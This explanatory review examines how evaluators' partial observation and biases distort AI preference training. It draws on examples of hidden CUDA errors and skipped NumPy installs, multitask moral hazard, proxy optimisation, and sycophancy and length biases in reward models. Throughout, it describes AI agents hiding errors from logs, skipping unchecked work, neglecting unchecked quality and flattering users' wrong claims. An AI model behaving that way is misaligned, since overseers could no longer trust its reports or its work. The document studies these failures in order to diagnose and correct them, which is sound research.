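When CUDA is unlikely to work, an evaluator's suspicion leads training to favor the wrong behavior. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, stopping is best, with a true return of 1, compared with −2.5 for an attempt with normal logging. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. Training therefore favors the attempt with normal logging. This is overjustification, because the agent accepts a lower true return to show that it isn't hiding anything.

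More moderate suspicion wouldn't help, because an agent that hides errors leaves the same silent log as one that stops, except when CUDA succeeds and the success appears in the log. Hiding errors therefore always looks better than stopping, whatever the evaluator believes about silent logs. Stopping is the best choice whenever the chance of success is below one in three, but standard training can never select it unless that chance is zero.

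### Skipped work and long logs

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the log records failures but not successes, unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a success without the long log is worth 5, a success with it is worth 4, and a failure is worth −1. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, trying without the long log is worth 2 on average, trying with it is worth 1.5, and skipping NumPy is worth 0.

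A log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean a quiet success or no attempt. Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success. The silent log then has an apparent return of 5t. An agent that skips NumPy gets this every time, so skipping looks better than the long log when 5t is above 1.5, or t above 30%. (For a success probability p and a reading cost r, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.)

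A trusting evaluator with t = 90% values skipping at 4.5, and training produces an agent that never tries to install NumPy. A sceptical evaluator with t = 10% values skipping at 0.5, and training produces an agent that does the work but attaches the unwanted log. Compared with the quiet attempt, the trusting evaluator loses 2 units and the sceptical one loses 0.5.

The quiet attempt is the best policy, but it doesn't earn the highest reward at any level of trust, because it earns 5t only when the installation succeeds, while skipping earns 5t every time. Setting trust to the level that is correct for the best policy wouldn't fix this. An agent that always attempts a quiet installation leaves a silent log only when it succeeds, so the evaluator should trust its silent logs completely. But an evaluator with complete trust would also give a reward of 5 for skipping NumPy.

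### Buyers who know the average

Akerlof's market fails even though buyers correctly judge the average quality of the cars on offer. By contrast, Lang and colleagues prove that in their model every policy's average apparent return equals its true return if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is at work, understands the environment and updates beliefs perfectly. Such an evaluator would value silent logs at 0 when they come from an agent that always skips NumPy, and at 5 when they come from one that always attempts it quietly. The overestimation in the examples arises because the evaluator applies a single belief to all silent logs, whichever policy produced them.

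That belief may have been accurate at the start. If the base policy skips NumPy one time in twenty and otherwise attempts it quietly, about 90% of its silent logs are successes, so 90% trust is right. Training on this trust then makes skipping more common until no silent log is a success. The evaluator is like a car buyer who keeps paying 1.5 after the best cars have left the market, except that the buyer's loss per car stays the same while the evaluator's grows.

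Lang and colleagues call their perfectly informed evaluator unrealistic. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) describe what a person would need to know when an AI assistant's policy keeps changing: how the environment works, the initial policy and the rule that updates it. With this knowledge, people can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant withholds information from them, though they become less certain. Emmons and colleagues also show that withholding isn't always against the person's interests, because an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person may do it, for example when the full information would lead the person to make more mistakes.

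Accurate beliefs about a policy would still not be enough for training, because the proof concerns a policy's average return, while evaluators usually compare individual outputs, often from the same policy. An evaluator who knew the policy perfectly without seeing any of its work could state its average return but would have no reason to prefer one output to another.

Lang and colleagues also describe a task in which training can't teach the best action, whatever fixed preferences the evaluator has. Actions B and C look the same to the evaluator, and action A looks different. C is best, but an AI that attempts C sometimes does A instead. If the evaluator prefers how B and C look, the AI learns to choose B, which always looks that way. If the evaluator prefers how A looks, the AI learns to choose A.

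The sceptical cases come closest to a lemons market. A quiet NumPy success is worth 5, but a sceptic who can't distinguish it from skipped work values it at 0.5. Similarly, the owner of a good car is offered the price of an average one. The long log then works like a guarantee, since it carries a penalty and proves that the work was done.

In another of their cases, no such proof is available, and the evaluator can't tell an excellent option from a terrible one. If the two are worth 10 and −30 and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the evaluator values the excellent option at the average, −10. The evaluator therefore prefers a mediocre option worth 5 that they could only mistake for something slightly worse.

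This resembles Akerlof's result in that good quality disappears because it looks like bad quality. But Akerlof's buyers have good reason to make low offers, whereas the evaluator's fear of the terrible option may be unfounded. Once training has made both options rare, few new examples remain that could correct that fear.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues propose a correction for cases where the developer knows what the evaluator believes. The developer looks for rewards that would explain the evaluator's labels given those beliefs, instead of treating the labels as judgements of what happened.

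In the NumPy example, the developer can infer from the trusting evaluator's choices that this evaluator values a silent log 4.5 units above the true value of skipping NumPy, which the developer can work out from other logs. Since this evaluator believes that a silent log hides a success with 90% probability, a success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 units more than skipping. For the sceptic, the difference is 0.5 and the probability is 10%, which also gives 5. The developer can therefore recover the right reward from either evaluator's labels, although standard training would lead to skipped work with the trusting evaluator and long logs with the sceptic.

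In the CUDA example, more than one set of rewards fits the evaluator's labels. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the labels determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a reward of 10 for both explains every choice, but so do 30 for a success with errors suppressed and −10 for one with normal logging. Training on the second pair would strongly favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom in the rewards the ambiguity, and more labels of the same kind can't reduce it.

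They tested the correction on both examples with a simulated evaluator.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard training chose | Corrected training chose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip | Quiet attempt | Quiet attempt |
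| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Long log | Quiet attempt | Quiet attempt |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard training never found it. The ambiguity explains the correction's failure in the first row. The same ambiguity was present in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correction's success to luck. In a separate test of standard training, they varied the beliefs and penalties. The policy switched exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA example, and it differed from the prediction in only four settings in the NumPy example.

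These experiments check the mathematics more than they provide evidence about real training. They involved no people or language models. The reward model was a list of one number per state, fitted to the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences. The simulated evaluator followed the assumed choice rule perfectly, and the correction used that evaluator's true beliefs.

In practice a developer could only estimate the beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, without ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but how small they need to be depends on the case. If the developer estimates the trusting evaluator's trust at 80% instead of 90%, the inferred value of a quiet success is 5.6 instead of 5, and the quiet attempt still has the higher value. If the developer estimates the sceptic's trust at 20% instead of 10%, the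 inferred value of a quiet success is 2.5. The quiet attempt then seems to be worth 0.75 and the attempt with a long log 1.5, so training makes the same mistake as without the correction. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive similar error bounds for a related problem, in which the learning system has to infer the hidden states.

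The correction can make training worse when more than one set of values fits the labels. Suppose two options that look alike to the evaluator are worth 1 each, and a third, distinguishable option is worth 2. Standard training correctly chooses the third. But if the evaluator considers the first two equally likely, values of 5 and −3 for them fit the labels just as well, because they also average 1. A developer who inferred those values would train the policy to choose the option assigned 5, which is actually worth 1.

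### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't hold probabilities over every possible history of a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about a limited number of features that matter to the evaluator. It also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't check. This brings the theory closer to ordinary chatbot answers, where the evaluator can read the whole text but often can't tell whether it's true.

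One of their examples concerns code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which contains a vulnerability. Because the evaluator never recognises a vulnerability, the ratings don't show how much the evaluator would mind one. A reward function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them.

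Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, removes the ambiguity. The developer can find the value of the vulnerability by comparing the evaluator's rating of this code with the rating of code that seems merely valid, then apply that value to the code where the evaluator missed the problem. In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that evaluators perceive can produce every combination that can really occur.

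The correction now needs a way to recognise the vulnerabilities that evaluators miss. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model. Its internal representation of the code would supply the true features, and its representation when prompted to think like a typical human evaluator would supply the perceived ones. They call the second step the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the code. They haven't tested the idea.

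Li and colleagues object that methods based on hand-specified beliefs don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a second model to search the full record of an agent's work for deception instead, and report less deception in experiments with small language models. Even a perfect account of the evaluator's beliefs would leave out some of the harm, because the theory of Lang and colleagues, as *RLHS* (2025) points out, doesn't cover what happens after the interaction to users who act on what they were told.

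## Why might quality that no one checks decline?

An agent that skips installing NumPy because the log would look the same either way is more like a worker who cuts corners than an owner who keeps a good car off the market. This is moral hazard, because the reward changes how good the work is. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

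One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

### When tasks compete for effort

In the version of the model that supports the critics, how unpleasant the work is for the worker depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind a certain amount of work. A worker on a fixed wage therefore still puts in some hours and is willing to split them as the employer asks.

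Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week, and the value of the teaching is the square root of (hours on tested skills × hours on untested skills). On a fixed wage, the teacher spends 20 hours on each, as the school asks, so the value is 20. The school then adds a bonus for test scores, large enough that the teacher works 45 hours. Each hour spent on untested skills now reduces the bonus, so the teacher spends all 45 on tested skills. Test scores rise, but the value of the teaching falls to √(45 × 0) = 0.

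Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose attention to detail nobody can measure. They prove that if the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for things that can be measured, such as finishing on time.

The result depends on the two tasks being substitutes, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on the other harder. They could also be complements. If pupils who read well are easier to teach to think, a bonus for reading scores can also improve their thinking, even though it isn't tested.

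### Leaving attributes out of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a similar result for an AI system whose goal leaves out some of what people want. They assume that:

- people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each;
- resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
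- the system's goal, called the proxy, rewards more of some attributes and ignores the rest;
- the system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can be.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

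In their example, a designer values four attributes of a content feed equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and can't fall below 0. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach 0, revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1, and the total drops to 14.1.

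Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their result requires that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, objects that attributes may have a minimum value high enough to prevent a net loss. In one example, happiness x and beauty y matter equally, resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The system ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Total value falls if both started at 3, but rises slightly if both started at 2. Neth also points out that the theorem doesn't establish how fast these changes happen.

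Optimizing an imperfect proxy can make true quality rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

Including every attribute in the goal wouldn't remove the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxy goals that reward everything people value but in the wrong proportions. A restaurant's AI system that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely if it gives meals too much weight. How bad the outcome can get depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. Such a system never wastes resources, though, because it ends at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling.

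Preference training doesn't satisfy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's last assumption, because the penalty for leaving the base policy stops it early. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe uses the same exponential weights as the ideal trained policy in the covariance rule. Suppose half the base policy's outputs are polished but unchecked and score 1, and the other half are carefully checked but plain and score 0. Under these weights, the share of checked outputs falls to 27% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 3, but never reaches zero.

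### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory directly to AI training. An AI model divides a fixed budget of effort among features of its output, each with diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only some of the features. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's true priorities, which the model is assumed to have partly absorbed:

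> effective weight of a checked feature = λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight
>
> effective weight of an unchecked feature = (1 − λ) × true weight

Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, unchecked features get less effort than they would under the developer's own priorities, or no more if the best plan already gives them nothing.

In this example, there is one checked and one unchecked feature, each with a reward weight and a true weight of 1. The effort budget is 100, and each feature's quality is the square root of the effort spent on it.

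| λ | Effort on checked feature | Effort on unchecked feature | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

The theorem compares the result with an ideal, not with earlier models. At λ = 0.5, the unchecked feature gets 20 units of a 100-unit budget instead of the ideal 50. If a newer model had a budget of 250 units, the same share would give the feature 50 units, but the ideal would be 125. Unchecked quality can therefore hold steady or improve from one model to the next while falling further behind what the newer model could achieve.

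Wang and Huang define a distortion index, a feature's effective weight divided by its true weight, to predict which features will decline. At λ = 0.5, the index is 1 for the checked feature above and 0.5 for the unchecked one. All unchecked features have an index of 1 − λ, the lowest value. Sycophancy fits this prediction if evaluators struggle to tell pleasing mistakes from unwelcome truths, because user satisfaction then has a higher index than accuracy.

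The index shows whether a feature gets too little effort only when it is compared with other features' indexes. Wang and Huang also read an index below 1 as a sign of too little effort, even for a checked feature, which is a mistake. If the checked feature's reward weight is 0.9 instead of 1, its index is 0.95, but it still gets 78 units of effort when 50 would be ideal.

They argue that developers can compute the index before release by calculating how a reward model's score responds to each feature. But a reward model scores text rather than a list of features, so to find the weight it gives to accuracy, a developer needs outputs that differ only in accuracy. That requires some way to check accuracy. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, avoids this problem by using a different index, based on how well a set of tests covers each feature. Two tests that each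 cover half of a feature together count as 75% coverage. This index shows which features are poorly tested, but poor testing does harm only if something draws effort away from those features.

### More tools and less coverage

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents gain tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one feature to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passed the right search result to the right program. If all pairs interact, 10 tools bring 55 features and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluation that checks three features per tool would cover 55% of the features with 10 tools and 6% with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

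The counting is plausible, but Wang and Huang's theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. Suppose there are many equally important features, λ is 0.5, and each checked feature has a reward weight of 1. The loss of total quality is 5% when the evaluation covers half the features, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The loss becomes small because, in this theory, the model follows the developer's true priorities on features the evaluation doesn't cover. The loss does grow if the total reward weight is held constant, and so becomes concentrated on the few features that evaluators still check. It is then 29% at a tenth and 71% at a hundredth.

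One objection is that an evaluator could score the result of the whole task, which would cover every interaction at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the model only one dimension of feedback and leaves all others uncontrolled. But a single number can depend on every feature. If the score were the developer's true valuation of the result, maximising it would produce exactly the right balance. Luo and colleagues' simulator also used a single number to reward the robot arm for actually completing its task, and this reward barely increased wrong-drawer openings. The score does have to respond to the hidden features, which is hard to arrange for a long report but easier for a program that has to run.

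Wang and Huang's theory predicts that the same model should do worse on features nobody evaluates when it has more tools. They leave testing this to future work.

### When sound work also scores better

Hidden quality often helps produce visible quality. In mathematics, a program that checks final answers usually can't judge the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half reach it 30% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. Attempts with sound reasoning earn 0.9 on average, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks it.

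In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simplified version of a common training algorithm. The result holds whenever sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. They also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training, using another language model to judge the reasoning. For any number of attempts up to 1,024, the trained model was more likely to reach a right answer by sound reasoning at least once.

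The benefit disappears when a model can find the answer without the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks, again rewarding only the answers. They cut the written reasoning short at different points to see how much the model's answer depended on it. They also tested whether a second model could reach the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the second model's success fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well or better.

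A shortage of effort is unlikely to explain this decline in unchecked quality. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the two measures, both improved and accuracy stayed the same. If the model had been dividing limited effort between reasoning and accuracy, improving the reasoning should have lowered accuracy. It seems more likely that the reasoning got worse because nothing in the reward supported it.

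Visible quality can also take so little effort to improve that no other quality has to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi in which a changed prompt raised a score for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt raised the score by mimicking the expected wording, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Wang and Huang accept that effort on checked features can benefit related unchecked ones, but argue that some under-investment in the unchecked features remains as long as the relation is imperfect. That is true of their ideal budget, but a policy in training may be far from using its budget well. Training can improve both checked and unchecked quality until one can rise only if the other falls.

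### What a language model might run short of

Wang and Huang's scarce resource is computation, which is always finite, but a limit forces a model to choose what to include only if the model reaches it. A model that can write a longer answer can add a check without leaving anything out. It has to choose when length is restricted or discouraged, for example because the developer caps the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or because evaluators lose patience. A check that evaluators can't see then takes up space without improving their ratings, so training tends to remove it.

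A model's abilities can create trade-offs too. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) treat the computation a model uses to answer as the budget. They represent limited ability separately, as combinations of features that a model can't produce. For instance, some models may be unable to stop inventing facts without getting worse in other ways. In their theory, a bigger budget yields more of everything but doesn't change which proportions a developer can get from a single model. Model capacity might also be scarce during training if learning a more pleasing style overwrites knowledge, which seems more plausible for a small model than for a large one.

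Training also limits how far the policy can move from the base policy, but this limit protects hidden quality. A teacher has to spend hours on untested skills every week, whereas a policy keeps its existing behavior by default and is penalized for changing it.

So "effort" is a loose description. Wang and Huang claim only that a model's behaviour looks as if it were dividing a budget, not that the model finds work unpleasant. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models respond to the cost of a check when that cost is explicit. In a text game, an agent could either earn a small reward for itself or pay to discover which of another agent's options was unsafe. Paying was better for the team, but the agent received only a share of the benefit, and Malenfant calculated the smallest share that made paying worthwhile for the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never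 paid when its share was just below this threshold and always paid when it was just above. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

Some models therefore behave like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker and others don't, at least when a prompt states the payoffs. The models stood to lose only points in a game, so the experiment doesn't show whether preference training teaches models to skimp on real checks.

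### Neglect without collapse

Akerlof's market collapses because a falling price leads owners to withdraw their cars. When tasks compete for effort, the policy keeps producing outputs, and they look better and better. Its effort shifts towards checked features as the evaluation gains influence, as in the table above. The teacher's sudden switch to tested skills is an extreme case because this teacher doesn't care which skills pupils learn. A teacher who also cared about the untested skills would move only some of the hours to the tested ones.

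Akerlof's owners have to know the quality of their cars, but this kind of neglect can happen even if a model doesn't know which of its outputs are flawed. The two accounts also make opposite predictions about a larger reward. A higher price brings better cars onto Akerlof's market, but a larger bonus for checked work draws more effort away from unchecked work.

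## What do human evaluators miss, and does it enter the reward model?

The theories so far assume that evaluators can't see some of what matters. Only experiments can show how much evaluators miss, and the effect on a reward model depends on the kind of mistake. An evaluator may click carelessly, share other evaluators' preference for confident prose, or fail to notice that a claim is false.

### Noise, bias and blindness

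Suppose one answer to a question, A, is correct but hesitant, while another, B, is confident but contains a false claim. If evaluators who noticed everything and ignored tone would score A one point higher, A would win 73% of their comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

In a real batch of labels, chance pushes A's share a little above or below 73%. More labels average out this random noise. With 100 labels on this pair, the learned lead is typically off by about 0.23 points, and with 10,000 by about 0.02. More labels don't remove the effect of careless clicking. If one vote in five is a coin toss, A wins 68% of the time and its learned lead settles at 0.78 points. A still leads because coin tosses shrink a lead without reversing it.

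A shared bias can reverse the ranking. If confidence is worth 1.5 points to every evaluator, B overtakes A by half a point, and more labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong number. If evaluators instead don't care about tone but can't spot the false claim, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns no penalty for the claim.

| Evaluators | A's share of wins | A's learned lead |
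|---|---|---|
| Notice everything, ignore tone | 73% | 1.00 |
| Same, but one vote in five is random | 68% | 0.78 |
| Notice everything, like confidence | 38% | −0.50 |
| Miss the false claim, ignore tone | 50% | 0 |
| Miss the false claim, like confidence | 18% | −1.50 |

Agreement between labellers, a common check on labels, can't distinguish these cases. Two labellers from the first row pick the same answer 61% of the time. Two from the last row agree 70% of the time, so the worse group looks more reliable. Unbiased labellers who can't tell which answer is correct agree half the time, as they would if they tossed coins. To find the problem, the developer needs someone who knows which answer is correct.

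Shared bias could also come from working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained stress may change which answers labellers prefer. In its version of the Bradley-Terry model, each score depends on the labeller's state, and the reward model learns from preferences averaged over those states. If many labellers work under the same strain, the shift would survive averaging, and checks on agreement wouldn't remove it. This is still a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators and safety labellers, with less on people who rank answers.

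### Confident mistakes

There is better evidence that confidence distorts judgement. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked crowdworkers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked ten types of error, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

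That low weight could mean that the raters overlooked the errors or that they didn't mind them. Crowdworkers also marked the errors, so a false claim that fooled both groups wasn't counted as one. The average penalty for false claims is therefore probably even smaller than the estimate.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring what evaluators miss. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Leaving refusals aside, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

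So a confident tone can raise an answer's rating directly, and it also makes errors harder to notice. Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, although better answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are an imperfect standard. They also didn't vary the crowdworkers' time or tools, so it isn't clear how many errors a slower check would have caught.

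Reward models show a similar preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on questions with known answers, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some answers. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to a hedged wrong answer, which is the opposite of what a user would want. The experiment didn't trace this preference to particular human labels, but labels with the bias that Hosking and colleagues found would be expected to produce it.

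### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that labels favour sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature mattered with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points (a lead of 0.24 points).

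Many users are right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this grading to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. One contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. The other, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

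The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

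Labellers' preference for agreeable answers is weak overall. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When one answer agreed more, labellers chose it in 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, which weakens the case that labellers like flattery.

The +23.4% figure is the exception. People who bring a bad moral argument or a one-sided account of a quarrel to Chatbot Arena seem to like having it confirmed. They wrote the prompts they vote on, so this fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the same person asks and judges. But it isn't a clean test, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. The grader may also make errors. It matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299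 test items, but an invalid claim that looks valid to both people and the grader would still be counted as valid.

Even well-founded labels could produce a flawed reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, the labels may favor responses that agree with the user for good reasons, yet the reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. It could then reward responses that agree with users who are wrong.

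Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat such users. For each reward model, they kept only questions on which it ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Ignorance of the answer can't explain this, since they had ranked it first without the suggestion. The researchers also tried to remove the preference by deleting a direction in the reward models' internal representations that corresponded to agreement. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. This would be expected if the reward models had learned a single broad preference for agreeing.

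But labels can't be the whole explanation. Three of the five reward models shared a training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions were 24%, 31% and 43%. Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on the order of the answer options and, weakly, on how closely the text resembled the style of particular language models. A reward model's biases can therefore come from the language model it started from or from its training, as well as from the people who labelled its data.

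### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. In 2024, the organisation behind it added the style of each answer to the calculation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression of the form

> P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × style difference)

γ and the models' strengths are estimated together from the votes. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, then standardized. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

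Length had a coefficient of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one unit on this scale has a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length.

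After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But a longer answer may deserve to win. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which may make an answer better as well as longer. Removing the whole effect of length would then also remove credit for the improvement.

The formula also can't correct for errors that voters miss. If voters believe a fluent false claim, their votes raise the estimated strength of the model that produced it, even after the adjustment for length and lists. "Strength" here means whatever voters respond to apart from the features the formula adjusts for.

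The organisation has since extended the method to cover an answer's sentiment, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), again with the caveat that positive answers might really be better. The effects of style stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, but they depend on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it left its new search leaderboard unadjusted because style had a different effect there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons, and corrected for two further biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation.

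Voters don't always favor longer or more heavily formatted answers, though. To test reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs of answers from Arena in which the voter chose one answer even though the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. These pairs show that voters can resist length and formatting, but they don't measure how often that happens.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. This shortcut is useful much of the time, because longer answers are often more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a related preference for vague answers that touch on many points. An evaluator in a hurry may mistake that breadth for thoroughness.

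Newer reward models don't necessarily favour length. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones of similar length, then had a language model pad the correct answers to almost three times as many words. The oldest of the five reward models they tested did no better than chance on the original pairs, but it often chose the correct answer once it was longer. Several newer ones were less likely to choose the correct answer after padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one.

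Human evaluators' bias therefore doesn't pass unchanged into every reward model. A developer can measure a response's length and correct for it, even if the correction overshoots, but has no such measurement for a false claim that nobody noticed.

### Where labels track hidden quality

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each answer was a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, or a persuasive argument that the user was right. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

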